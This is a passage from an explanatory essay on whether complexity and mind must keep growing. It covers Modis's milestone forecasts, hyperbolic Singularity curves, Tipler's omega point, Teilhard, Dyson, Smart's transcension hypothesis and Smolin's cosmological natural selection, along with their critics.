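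*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) applies the S-curve to complexity. Modis started with the astronomer Carl Sagan's calendar of cosmic history and three lists of 25 events: one from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, one from himself and the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and one from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, and a handful of scientists suggested an event or two each. Together these sources gave him 128 events since the domestication of fire. He sorted them into time bins that get wider farther back and took the peaks as 14 milestones, from fire 700,000 years ago to AI in 2023.

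Modis defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all 14 milestones are equally important, so a milestone followed by a short gap must have added more complexity:

ΔC = I ÷ ΔT

Here ΔC is the complexity that a milestone adds, ΔT is the number of years to the next one, and I is a milestone's importance, which is the same for all milestones. The units are arbitrary, and his figures correspond to I = 1. The Renaissance came 311 years before the next milestone, so it added 1/311, or 0.003. The Internet, grouped with the sequencing of the human genome, came 28 years before AI and added 0.036. AI has no measured value yet, because nobody knows when the next milestone will come.

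Modis fitted a bell-shaped curve to the 13 measured values, plotted against milestone number rather than date. The curve peaks between the Internet and AI. He forecasts that AI will add 0.035, that the next comparable milestone will come in 2052 and add 0.025, and that the one after that will come in 2092. When he used only the 56 events that appeared at least twice in his data, he got 2050 for the next milestone. He suggests that this milestone might combine advances in fields such as bioengineering, neuroscience and quantum computing. He also thinks society should try to flatten the curve by slowing down, so that people can enjoy complexity for longer, which is nearly the opposite of the duty claim.

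In Modis's forecast, the complexity that each milestone adds peaks and then declines, so total complexity keeps rising, but more slowly. The 13 measured additions sum to about 0.09, and the ceiling of his fitted S-curve is 0.19, so the total would roughly double before levelling off. Modis describes complexity itself as declining because he uses "complexity" to mean the amount each milestone adds, and links the sum of these amounts to entropy.

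### One set of dates, two futures

Modis's 13 measured values rise throughout because each gap in his data is shorter than the one before. The peak and the downturn after it appear only in the part of the curve that he extrapolated.

A hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, fits the same dates about as well as Modis's bell-shaped curve. The table below compares the five most recent gaps with both curves, using Modis's published parameters for his. In the hyperbola, each gap is (2045 − year) ÷ 2.1.

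| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Modis's curve | Runaway curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance | 1458 | 311 | 291 | 280 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1769 | 127 | 139 | 131 |
| Modern physics | 1896 | 55 | 71 | 71 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1951 | 44 | 41 | 45 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 | 28 | 24 |

Both curves miss the gap after modern physics by the same amount, and neither clearly fits the other gaps better. Their forecasts after 2023 are almost entirely different. Modis forecasts a gap of 27 to 29 years, followed by progressively longer ones. The runaway curve gives gaps of about ten, five and three years, and infinitely many milestones before 2045. The earlier dates can't show which curve is right because, as Modis notes, the values before the Renaissance are tiny and follow a plain exponential. His three-parameter curve therefore gets its shape from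 about five points.

### How far to trust the milestones

A list of milestones can show acceleration even if nothing accelerated. Suppose people remember one event from 1,000 years ago, one from 500 years ago, one from 250, and so on, because they remember less of the more distant past. The gap after each event is half its age, so the rate of events per year is always 2 divided by the number of years before the present. This is almost exactly Korotayev's formula, with 2 in place of 2.054 and the present in place of 2029.

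In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found that the gaps between great events over 40,000 years seemed to shrink to nothing between 2030 and 2040. But he asked whether this was a by-product of how humans allocate memory to the past. His follow-up, *2006* (2007), suggests that people and history books may give equal space to periods that get exponentially longer the farther back they are.

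If so, history should always seem to explode near the date the chart is drawn. The blog The Technium makes this point about Kurzweil's log-log plots, where the explosion is always about now. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated a similar date and got 1921 by one method and 2025 by another. Modis's peaks behave in much the same way. In his 2002 analysis, complexity was near its maximum, with the Internet at the top. In his 2025 analysis, the Internet fell slightly before the top and AI was next to the top.

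Modis replies that people are unlikely to forget the most important events, and that his forecast rests mainly on the centuries since the Renaissance, which historians know well. This answers the worry about forgetting, but not the one about grouping. His bins get wider with age, so events far apart in the distant past can count as one milestone, which lengthens the gaps between older milestones. Buddha, Greek democracy, Archimedes and the Roman Empire, which span about 500 years, form one milestone, while the Internet and AI, 28 years apart, form two.

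The agreement between the two lists that Korotayev studied is weaker evidence than it looks. He stresses how different they are. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, one has ten milestones and the other seven, and few match. If lists of different events give the same curve, the curve may reflect how people space events rather than what happened. His formula explains 99.9 per cent of the variation, but this is unremarkable because the rates span eight powers of ten. A hyperbola would still explain about 99.5 per cent if each gap between milestones were wrong by a random factor of up to two in either direction.

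The assumption that all milestones are equally important has odd consequences. The Internet is credited with adding about 15,000 times as much complexity as the domestication of fire because the next milestone followed it sooner. The complexity credited to AI also depends on events that have not happened. If another milestone arrives in 2030, AI will have added 1/7, or 0.14, which is four times the forecast. If none ever arrives, it will have added nothing, even though the AI of 2023 is the same in both cases. The formula measures how closely spaced the milestones are, which is a measure of complexity only if Modis is right to assume that they are equally important.

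### The forecasts and AI in late 2026

Kurzweil's forecast about AI itself has held up well so far. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass a Turing test, meaning that its written conversation would be indistinguishable from a person's. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The hyperbolic forecasts have been much less accurate. Korotayev's formula implies about five milestones between 2000 and December 2026, each on a par with the printing press or the discovery of DNA's structure. Modis counts one. The version fitted to Panov's list implies one every two weeks by early December 2026. This objection is old. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) describes how the blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's chart and found that major innovations should already have been arriving about once a week.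 Kurzweil replied, in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), that it isn't valid to extend a log-log plot. He is right, but that also means the chart, titled "Countdown to Singularity", can't be used to predict when the singularity will happen.

Modis had expected the milestone after the Internet in about 2033, but by his own dating it came ten years early. Progress since 2023 does not refute his new forecast, because better AI is not necessarily a separate milestone, but it does weaken one reason for expecting a slowdown. Korotayev's mechanism depends on the number of inventors, and Modis suggests that complexity follows population growth with a delay of about 25 years. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, so the amount of research no longer depends only on how many people are born. A change as important as the Internet before about 2035 would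 give AI a value more than twice as high as any that Modis has measured, which would contradict his curve.

### Complexity in a closed system

Modis also appeals to physics, where there is a better argument that complexity must eventually fall. That argument applies to isolated systems, such as the cup of coffee and cream, which is most complex when half mixed. Aaronson and colleagues tested this idea in a computer simulation.

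They filled the top half of a square grid with cream particles and the bottom half with coffee. At each step, the program picked a neighbouring pair of unlike particles at random and swapped them. To estimate entropy, they compressed the grid with an ordinary file-compression program and measured the size of the file. To estimate complexity, they blurred the grid by averaging small squares of cells, sorted the averages into mostly coffee, mostly cream or mixed, and then compressed the result. Blurring removes the random detail and leaves the larger shapes.

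Entropy rose towards a maximum, while complexity rose and then fell. On larger grids, peak complexity grew in proportion to the length of a side, and the time to reach it grew in proportion to the number of particles. Complexity fell because the blurred picture of a fully mixed cup is a uniform grey.

The rise is less certain. In a second version of the simulation, cream particles moved independently and could share a cell. The blurring method made complexity appear to rise and fall here too, because tiny fluctuations produced a ragged edge wherever a smooth gradient crossed the line between two categories, and that edge took a lot of space to describe. After Aaronson and colleagues switched to seven categories and smoothed out cells that differed slightly from the rest of their row, the rise and fall nearly vanished in the second version but remained in the first.

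They also proved that the second version always stays simple. The average amount of cream in each row depends only on the size of the grid and the time elapsed, so a short program can calculate the whole blurred picture from those two numbers. Entropy increased in both versions, but only the one in which particles got in each other's way became complex, so rising entropy does not guarantee a complex middle period. The evidence that the first version becomes complex is numerical rather than a proof, because a compression program can find a short description but can't rule out a shorter one.

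### Heat death

The universe may behave like the cup. It began as a smooth, hot plasma, which was simple to describe. Aaronson and colleagues give the usual prediction that it will end in heat death. Black holes would evaporate, accelerating expansion would scatter the remaining particles, and after about 10¹⁰⁰ years only a thin, even spread would be left. Stars, cells and computers, including computronium, would stop because there would be no temperature differences to drive them.

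If the universe is heading for heat death, complexity cannot rise forever, and the strongest form of the inevitability claim is false. But heat death gives no reason to expect a peak in the 2020s. The universe is about 10¹⁰ years old, a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁰⁰ years that heat death would take. Modis reasons that complexity peaks around the middle of entropy's rise, but on Egan's estimate the entropy of the observable universe is only about 1/10¹⁹ of its limit. Human society is also not a closed system, since it runs on energy from the Sun and sends its waste heat into space. Its complexity could fall next year or rise for billions of years without breaking any law of thermodynamics.

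Heat death also depends on the universe continuing to expand, and the physicist Frank Tipler has proposed that life could escape it in a universe that collapses instead.

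## The omega point in Teilhard and Tipler

Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, calls the end of his collapsing universe the omega point. He took the name from the Jesuit palaeontologist Teilhard, who used it for a final state of greatest complexity and mind towards which evolution moves. Teilhard argued from fossils and faith and Tipler from cosmology, but both hold a very strong form of the inevitability claim, in which mind keeps growing and never dies out.

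### Teilhard's law of complexity and consciousness

Teilhard spent much of his career in China, where he helped study the site of Peking Man. The Catholic Church would not let him publish his ideas about evolution, so his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, came out only in 1955, the year he died. He asks readers at the start to treat it purely as a scientific treatise.

Teilhard's law of complexity and consciousness is that the two rise together. He thought that everything has an outside, which science studies, and an inside, which is consciousness in some degree. He reasoned that evolution never produces anything wholly new, only what already existed in a fainter form, so even a molecule must have a trace of mind. He therefore divided energy into tangential energy, which physicists measure, and radial energy, which is psychic and increases as matter becomes more complex.

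Teilhard measured evolution by the development of the brain. Nervous systems had become more elaborate in many animal lineages, above all among the primates, and he took this as proof that evolution has a direction. He compared the start of human thought to water boiling, when a little extra heat after a long rise in temperature changes the state of the whole. From then on, he held, the Earth had a noosphere (from the Greek word for mind), a layer of thought around the planet like the biosphere, the layer of living things. Time's *Theology* summarises his view that evolution had continued, but its emphasis had shifted from the material to the spiritual.

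Teilhard shared the idea of the noosphere with the Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, who was lecturing in Paris in the 1920s when Teilhard and the philosopher Édouard Le Roy were developing it. For Vernadsky, the noosphere was a stage in the history of the biosphere, in which human thought and labour change the planet on a geological scale. His version required neither radial energy nor a final goal, so one can accept it and reject what Teilhard added. In 1945 Vernadsky wrote that thought is not a form of energy, and he left open how it could then alter the material world.

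Teilhard expected the noosphere to contract, because a growing population cannot spread out forever on a sphere, and as people press closer together they exchange more ideas and come to think more as one. He extended this process to a single point, Omega, where individual minds unite without losing their identities. He also argued that Omega must exist already. If it were only a product of human minds, it would perish with them when the Earth became uninhabitable, and in his view love can bind people together only if there is already something to love. He therefore held that Omega draws evolution towards itself, and he identified it with God. Natural selection has no such pull, because it can act only on organisms as they are now.

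### Medawar's review and the defence

The biologist Peter Medawar wrote the best-known attack on the book in 1961, a year after sharing a Nobel Prize. His review, *The Phenomenon of Man*, calls most of the book "nonsense, tricked out with a variety of metaphysical conceits". Much of the review is about style, but it contains several substantial objections.

Medawar objects that Teilhard uses scientific words as metaphors and then relies on them as if they kept their scientific meaning. Teilhard describes consciousness as a form of energy in one passage, and elsewhere as a dimension or as something made of particles. Medawar also objects that Teilhard's evidence for a direction in evolution is circular. Teilhard sets plants aside because they have no nervous system, is uneasy about insects, and rests his case on primates, so he finds a trend toward larger brains by following only the lineages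 that show it. Medawar also thinks Teilhard is wrong to suppose that evolution defies the second law of thermodynamics.

He does find a sensible idea in "radial energy". A fertilised human egg contains richer genetic instructions than a bacterium, so the term could simply mean information. But he sees no reason to call information consciousness.

Teilhard's defenders included eminent biologists. Julian Huxley wrote the introduction to the English edition and praised its rigour, though he could not follow Teilhard on the supernatural. Theodosius Dobzhansky, one of the founders of modern evolutionary theory, called Teilhard a great thinker in 1973. He quoted with approval Teilhard's description of evolution as a light that illuminates all facts, which Medawar had ridiculed. Defenders also point out, and Medawar concedes, that Teilhard accepted a large role for trial and error. Others say Medawar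 misjudged the book, which they see as a religious vision informed by science. This is probably the fairest reading, but Teilhard asked for the book to be read as science, and a religious vision gives no scientific support to the inevitability claim.

Teilhard's idea that matter has always had some trace of mind is stronger than Medawar's mockery suggests. Some philosophers still defend it under the name of panpsychism, arguing, much as he did, that consciousness could not arise from wholly unconscious parts. But the idea doesn't support his Omega point, because even if electrons had some experience, that would not show where evolution was going.

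### How life could last forever

Tipler's version replaces the spiritual pull with general relativity and the theory of computation. He developed it in papers from the 1980s onwards and set it out at length in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (Tipler, 1989) defines a living thing as anything that encodes information which natural selection preserves, and a person as a computer program that could pass the Turing test. Under these definitions, life need not be biological. Tipler expects life in the far future to consist of intelligent computers, so he also holds the carrier claim.

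He says that life lasts forever if it meets three conditions:

1. Information processing continues along at least one path to the very end of time.
2. The total amount of information processed is infinite, and its results can reach that path.
3. The amount of stored information grows without limit.

The storage condition is needed because a computer with a fixed memory must eventually repeat itself. A computer with 10 bits has only 1,024 possible states, and one with 300 bits has more states than the observable universe has atoms, but the number is still finite. Tipler calls this repetition the Eternal Return Problem in his 1992 paper *The ultimate fate of life in universes which undergo inflation*. It gives him a reason for complexity to grow forever that does not depend on any cosmic tendency. In his account, minds must keep growing to survive, because a mind that stopped would end up having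 the same thoughts over and over.

Each irreversibly stored bit costs at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. If life spends power P, the number of bits it can process is therefore at most

N = ∫ P ÷ (kT ln 2) dt

For N to be infinite, the power must stay high enough relative to the temperature for long enough. In a collapsing universe, the temperature rises without limit, so each bit takes more and more energy. Tipler argues that the supply of energy rises too. In a closed universe, which is finite but has no edge, the positive energy of matter and radiation exactly balances the negative energy of gravity. As the universe shrinks, its gravitational energy becomes ever more negative, so the positive energy can grow without limit.

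An engine also needs a temperature difference to do work. Most closed universes supply one because they collapse unevenly, shrinking in two directions while stretching in the third. Radiation gets hotter along the shrinking directions and cooler along the stretching one, and life could run its computers on the difference.

The collapse takes a finite time, but a computer can perform infinitely many steps in that time if it speeds up fast enough. Suppose it runs at 100 steps a second when one second remains, and its speed rises smoothly, doubling each time the remaining time halves. It performs about 69 steps during the first half second and about 69 more during each later halving. The remaining time can halve without end, so the total is infinite. If the speed rose by a factor of only 1.4 at each halving, the computer would perform about 200 steps in the whole last second. Tipler thinks the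 time a mind experiences depends on how many thoughts it has, so life in the faster case would seem to last forever.

The remaining problem is communication between the parts of a mind. Most collapsing universes form event horizons, boundaries that would permanently block signals between those parts. To prevent this, life has to spread through the entire universe and nudge the collapse so that light can circle the universe first in one direction and then in another, infinitely many times. If there are no event horizons, every path through space and time ends at the same point, which is Tipler's omega point.

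| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| A closed universe can recollapse | Allowed by general relativity |
| Uneven collapse supplies unlimited energy | Follows from general relativity, which fails at extreme density |
| Infinitely many steps fit into finite time | Sound mathematics, if a machine can keep speeding up |
| No event horizons form | Possible, but infinitely unlikely without steering |
| Life fills the universe and steers it | Assumption |
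| Computers work at any temperature | Assumption |

Physicists have no tested theory for the last 10⁻⁴³ seconds or so of a collapse, when general relativity fails and gravity would need a quantum description. In the example above, the computer would have performed only about 10,000 steps by then, and the infinitely many remaining steps would all take place under unknown laws.

### From "life can" to "life must"

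In 1989 Tipler presented the survival of life as an assumption, from which he derived what the universe would have to be like. He told the science writer John Horgan, in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, that his 1994 book merely explored the consequences of that assumption, and that he can now prove the theory from the laws of physics. The argument appears in Tipler's *The Ultimate Future of the Universe* (2001) and at greater length in Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*:

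1. Quantum mechanics never destroys information. This principle is called unitarity.
2. If the universe expanded forever, black holes would evaporate completely and destroy the information inside them, as Stephen Hawking calculated. So the universe must eventually collapse.
3. If the collapse produced event horizons, a limit on information called the Bekenstein bound would force the universe's entropy down towards zero. The second law of thermodynamics forbids that, so there can be no event horizons.
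4. A collapse without event horizons is infinitely improbable unless something intelligent steers it. So intelligent life must exist and must survive to the end.

Tipler concludes that the survival of life is "one of the goals of the universe". He adds that unitarity is itself a kind of purpose, because it allows physicists to calculate the past from the future as well as the reverse. But that only means the equations work in both directions. An astronomer can calculate last year's position of the Moon from next year's eclipse, but this doesn't show that the Moon moved in order to produce the eclipse.

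Tipler's claim that eternal expansion would destroy information was already disputed when he made it, and he reports that the astronomer Martin Rees objected to it at a conference. Most physicists who work on the problem now think that the information escapes as black holes evaporate, and calculations since 2019 have strengthened that view. Tipler replies that rival solutions need new laws of physics, whereas his needs only general relativity. But if information does escape, a universe can expand forever without violating unitarity, and the first step of Tipler's argument fails.

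Tipler's use of the Bekenstein bound is also open to question. The cosmologists George Ellis and David Coule used the same bound to argue that the amount of information any closed universe can hold falls to zero near the end, when Tipler needs it to become infinite. He answers in *Genesis* that this would break the second law of thermodynamics once the radiation reached about 50,000 gigaelectronvolts. That is only around four times the energy of collisions in the Large Hadron Collider, and he thinks the bound and the second law both surely hold there. His reply is fair, but it suggests a simpler conclusion, that this form of the bound does not apply to a whole collapsing universe. Raphael Bousso proposed a different bound in 1999 partly because of such cases. If he is right, Ellis and Coule's objection fails, and so does Tipler's proof that there can be no event horizons.

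The appeal to life depends entirely on those earlier steps. Tipler argues that an infinitely improbable ending has to happen, so someone must be there to arrange it. When an argument implies that something infinitely improbable must happen, it is usually more reasonable to doubt one of the premises.

### Ellis, Oppy and Deutsch

Ellis reviewed *The Physics of Immortality* in *Nature* in 1994 and called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience", a phrase the philosopher Graham Oppy quotes in *Colonising the Galaxies*. Ellis's main physical objection is that the rising heat would break up molecules, then atoms, then atomic nuclei, so nothing could reliably store or process complex information. Tipler accepts that ordinary matter would not survive, but he predicts that the number of possible particle states rises without limit as energy increases, which would leave something to compute with. No experiment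 has come near the energies needed to test this prediction.

Oppy lists six assumptions behind Tipler's theory and finds no good reason to believe any of them. He also points out that Tipler opens the book by promising solid results of modern science, but writes much later that he does not yet believe in the omega point himself because its only support so far is theoretical beauty.

Tipler's theological claims are weaker still. Life near the end of time would fill the universe, control all its energy and store unlimited information, so he calls it omnipresent, omnipotent and omniscient. It could also raise the dead by simulating them. Oppy replies that a perfect simulation of a person is only a representation of that person. Philosophers who think that minds are programs would disagree, but they would still need a reason to expect whoever controls the computers to simulate the dead.

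The physicist David Deutsch defended the core of the theory in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) but rejected Tipler's religious conclusions as exaggerated. He started from what he calls the Turing principle, that it is physically possible to build a universal computer able to simulate any physically possible environment. Such a computer needs unlimited memory and steps, which Deutsch thought only an omega-point universe could provide, so he inferred that ours must be one. The collapse of such a universe is chaotic, so small errors would grow quickly and someone would have to correct them with ever better technology. He concluded that intelligence and the growth of knowledge would last until the end of the universe.

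Deutsch considers the objection that nobody has seen a computer perform more than a finite number of steps. He answers that people should take their best theories seriously as explanations, and that a principle of merely approximate universality would explain nothing. This reply is weak because engineers can explain everything that real computers do without assuming that any computer could run forever.

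In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch wrote that astronomers had refuted the omega-point theory by finding that the expansion of the universe is speeding up.

### The accelerating universe

In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported that distant exploding stars were dimmer, and therefore farther away, than they should be if gravity were slowing the expansion of the universe. Dark energy, as the cause is now called, makes the expansion accelerate. If dark energy stays constant, the universe will never collapse. Life also could not fill it, because signals sent today would never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, which Tipler puts at about 10 billion light years. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) treats the discovery as damaging to the theory because the omega point needs a universe that recollapses.

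Tipler replies that life will stop the acceleration of the universe's expansion. In his account, dark energy exists because the universe contains more matter than antimatter, which keeps the Higgs field (the field that gives particles their mass) slightly above its lowest energy. Our descendants will want to turn matter completely into energy, because that yields about 140 times as much as fusing hydrogen into helium. If they destroy enough matter, the Higgs field will fall to its lowest energy, the acceleration will stop and the universe will collapse.

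No one has observed the process Tipler needs, which is the reverse of the one that produced the excess of matter in the early universe. His explanation of dark energy is also far from the usual one. Life could not destroy matter beyond the limit of 10 billion light years, so in the 2007 paper he concludes that other civilisations must exist, about one in each region of that size. In the interview with Horgan he says instead that controlling the acceleration would let life from a single source fill the universe. He keeps the conclusion that life survives while changing the physics behind it, so the conclusion looks more like an assumption the physics has to fit than a prediction.

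Recent work has made a collapse seem less far-fetched. In March 2025 the team that runs the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported that dark energy may be weakening. The evidence ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova data the team included, and physicists usually want five. Later that year Young-Wook Lee's group at Yonsei University in Seoul corrected supernova distances for the age of the stars that exploded, and concluded that the expansion is already slowing. Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye fitted a model to some of the new data in which the universe stops growing in about 11 billion years and collapses about 20 billion years from now.

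Even if that model is right, it would restore only one of Tipler's conditions, the final collapse. The collapse results from a negative cosmological constant, a permanent background energy that pulls the universe together, and Tipler's 2001 paper rules out universes that have one. His theory also requires a closed universe, but present measurements are consistent with a flat, infinite one, which life could never fill.

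A closed universe would have to be enormous to look as flat as ours does. Tipler puts the contribution of curvature at much less than 1 per cent of the universe's total density. At 1 per cent, the far side of the universe would be more than 400 billion light years away. A signal sent from Earth today at the speed of light would cover only a few tens of billions of light years before a collapse in 20 billion years. To steer the collapse, life would need to have started independently in at least hundreds of places, and those civilisations would have to cooperate even though most of them could not exchange a message before the collapse was over.

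### Dyson's endless thought in the cold

Weakening dark energy might fade to nothing without causing a collapse, and the universe would then expand forever at a slowing rate. That would suit the physicist Freeman Dyson's older proposal better than Tipler's. Dyson argued in *Time without end* (1979) that life could last forever in an expanding universe on a finite store of energy.

Dyson's scheme is almost the reverse of Tipler's, because life slows down as the universe cools instead of speeding up as it heats. Dyson assumed that a creature could adapt to lower temperatures under a scaling law in which halving its temperature makes it think half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought uses half as much energy. If it has a trillion thoughts at each temperature before halving it again, each trillion takes half the energy of the one before. The total energy never exceeds twice that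 of the first trillion, although the number of thoughts is infinite. Very cold creatures cannot get rid of heat quickly enough, so they would have to hibernate between spells of thinking. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could go on forever with about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman replied in *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that life cannot be eternal if consciousness has a physical, computational basis. A finite mind eventually has to erase old memories to make room for new ones, and erasing them takes energy. Constant dark energy gives space a minimum temperature, which Tipler's 2001 paper puts at about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, so a finite supply of energy can erase only a finite number of bits. At that temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, and a civilisation that turned the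 entire mass of the Sun into energy could erase about 10¹⁰⁰ bits. The 1999 mailing-list post *Cold and Dark?* also reports their argument that quantum fluctuations would sooner or later break any alarm clock meant to wake a hibernating creature.

Krauss and Starkman say their conclusion holds well beyond universes with constant dark energy. They make an exception for exotic effects of strong gravity, the conditions under which Tipler's scheme would operate. Dyson accepted that a digital mind, which stores a fixed number of bits, could not last forever. He thought an analogue mind might, because it could store memories in continuous quantities such as the distances between particles, which can keep growing as the universe expands.

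Deutsch ended up closer to Dyson than to Tipler. In 2011 he suggested that future minds might draw unlimited energy from dark energy, gathering it from ever greater distances and thinking ever more slowly without noticing. Nobody has a way to extract work from dark energy. Even with such a method, Krauss and Starkman's objection about finite information would remain, because under constant dark energy a civilisation can reach only a finite part of the universe.

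## The transcension hypothesis

Tipler's minds have to fill the universe to survive. The futurist John Smart expects advanced minds to do the reverse and withdraw into spaces so small and dense that they resemble black holes. He calls this fate transcension, and he offers it as a reason why nobody has found any sign of aliens. He proposed it in 2002 and published a fuller version, *The transcension hypothesis*, in the journal Acta Astronautica in 2012. The argument has five steps:

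1. The universe both evolves and develops. Its evolution is unpredictable, but its development follows a set course, like that of an embryo.
2. As part of this development, the leading systems use less and less space, time, energy and matter for each unit of computing.
3. The shrinking ends at something like a black hole.
4. Every civilisation that lasts long enough therefore turns inward, and its signals stop.
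5. The few that stay outside are developmental failures.

Smart expects the minds that turn inward to be machines, and he thinks their arrival is inevitable. *The Goodness of the Universe* (Smart, 2021) describes the acceleration towards them as "a train that we could not stop even if we wanted to".

### Doing more with less

Smart calls the second step STEM compression, after space, time, energy and matter. In his account, the places where complexity grows fastest have become steadily smaller, from galaxies to the surfaces of planets, then brains and computer chips. Chips are his best example. The number of computations a computer could do with one joule doubled about every 1.6 years between the 1940s and 2009, a roughly trillionfold gain.

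The cosmologist John Barrow noticed in 1998 that people had gained more from controlling small things than large ones. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, he devised a scale that ranks civilisations by how small a thing they can control. It starts with objects of their own size and goes down through genes, molecules, atoms, nuclei and elementary particles to the structure of space and time. The better-known scale of the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev runs the other way, ranking civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy.

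Black holes have properties that would suit a computing civilisation. Matter that spirals into a fast-spinning one can release up to about 42 per cent of its mass as energy, some 60 times what hydrogen fusion yields. Large black holes are also extremely cold. One with the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin, so a computer that could dump its waste heat there would need about 40 million times less energy to erase a bit than one that dumped it into empty space today. Smart adds that a black hole's gravity bends light like a lens, so tiny machines in orbit around one could use it as a telescope. Clocks also run slowly near a black hole, so the machines would reach the future in less of their own time. Someone who hovered 1 per cent farther from the centre than the horizon would see ten years pass outside for each year of their own.

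That last property is also a drawback, since everyone farther away gets ten years of computing for each year near the horizon. Greater density does not by itself mean more computing either. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The limit depends on its energy, so squeezing the kilogram into a black hole does not raise it, although signals would take less time to cross. By Lloyd's figures, the kilogram's memory would shrink from about 10³¹ bits when spread through a litre to about 4 × 10¹⁶ as a black hole. A black hole's memory grows with the square of its mass, so a civilisation living in one would have good reason to collect more matter, most of which is around other stars.

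Smart thinks people could build something like a black hole within a thousand years. He relies partly on an estimate, which he recalls as Krauss's, that a "galactic Moore's law" might run for another 600 years. Krauss and Starkman did publish such a figure in 2004, but as an upper limit for a civilisation that expands as far as physics allows. Six hundred years at one doubling every 18 months is 400 doublings, or a factor of about 10¹²⁰. They reached that number by counting all the energy such a civilisation could ever gather from an accelerating universe.

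### A universe with ancestors

Smart believes that planets with life resemble identical twins raised apart, who have similar bodies but think different thoughts. In his view, the planets produce different species and cultures, but nearly all of them arrive at intelligence, then machines, then transcension. His rule of thumb is that about 95 per cent of change in a complex system is unpredictable, but that the predictable 5 per cent matters just as much in the long run. Smart (2009), in *Evo Devo Universe?*, calls the idea a "speculative philosophy" and separates it from the established biology of evolution and development, from which he borrows it.

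The analogy between the universe and an embryo requires more than regular laws. Stars of the same mass also go through the same stages, but only because gravity and nuclear physics largely determine those stages. An embryo follows a plan inherited from its ancestors, and natural selection removed the plans that failed. If the universe develops towards intelligence in the same sense, it must have had parents and inherited something from them that selection favoured.

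Smart finds such a history in cosmological natural selection, which the physicist Lee Smolin proposed in 1992 and summarized in *Temporal naturalism* (2013). In this hypothesis, the collapse inside a black hole "bounces" and starts a new universe whose physical constants differ slightly from its parent's. Universes that make many black holes have many offspring, so a typical universe should have constants close to the best values for making black holes. Most black holes form when massive stars die, and carbon and oxygen help cool the clouds where such stars form. Smolin can therefore explain, without referring to life, why our universe makes plenty of both elements.

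That explanation is hard to test, because any universe with people in it must contain carbon, whether or not universes reproduce. Smolin concedes in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* that he cannot claim such facts as unique predictions. He looked instead for a constant that affects black holes but not life, and chose the mass of the strange quark. If it is light enough, particles called kaons collect inside neutron stars, the dense remnants of exploded stars. The kaons soften the core, so lighter remnants can collapse into black holes. According to *Is there a Darwinian Evolution of the Cosmos?*, there would be at least ten times fewer black holes if this did not happen. Selection should therefore have made the strange quark light, so no neutron star should be very heavy.

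Estimates of the heaviest neutron star that cosmological natural selection allows have changed over time. Smolin's *The status of cosmological natural selection* put the limit at about 1.6 times the Sun's mass. According to *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological Natural Selection* (2008), a neutron star of about two solar masses would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis or falsify it. Astronomers then measured one at 1.97. In *A perspective on the landscape problem* (2012), Smolin denies that this was a falsification but calls the theory "highly vulnerable", and by 2013 his limit was two solar masses. Astronomers have since measured the neutron star J0740+6620 at about 2.08, with an uncertainty of 0.07. That is not quite decisive, but each new measurement has been worse for Smolin's hypothesis.

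The test may be faulty. *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes* (2024) points out that exploding stars may leave few remnants in the relevant mass range, so lowering the limit would hardly increase the number of black holes. Leonard Susskind, one of the founders of string theory, raised a deeper objection in *Cosmic Natural Selection*. Universes might also reproduce through eternal inflation, in which rapidly expanding space keeps producing new regions. Smolin's reasoning would then predict that we live in the universe with the largest possible cosmological constant, but ours is tiny. Susskind also doubts that the constants would change only slightly at a bounce, as inheritance requires.

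Even if Smolin is right, Smart still has to show that minds affect how universes reproduce. In Smolin's theory, universes reproduce through black holes formed from dead stars, and minds play no part. Astronomers estimated in 2022 that the observable universe holds about 4 × 10¹⁹ such black holes, or around 40 million per galaxy if there are a trillion galaxies. To raise the number of offspring by 1 per cent, civilisations would have to make an average of 400,000 black holes per galaxy. Smart could answer that minds might improve what a new universe inherits rather than add to the number of universes, but nobody has proposed a way to check that. Without such an effect, selection would not favour universes that develop minds, let alone ones whose minds move into black holes.

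### Why the sky is silent

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi was discussing aliens over lunch at Los Alamos when he asked where everybody was. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between estimates that intelligent life should be common and the lack of evidence for it. Universe Today traces the question to the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who raised it in 1933 and suggested that aliens might be waiting for us to mature.

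A rough calculation shows why the silence is puzzling. Suppose a civilisation sends ships at 1 per cent of the speed of light to stars 10 light years away, so that each trip takes 1,000 years. If the settlers then need another 1,000 years to build their own ships, the frontier advances 10 light years every 2,000 years and crosses the galaxy's 100,000 light years in 20 million years. The galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, so one such civilisation could have filled it hundreds of times over.

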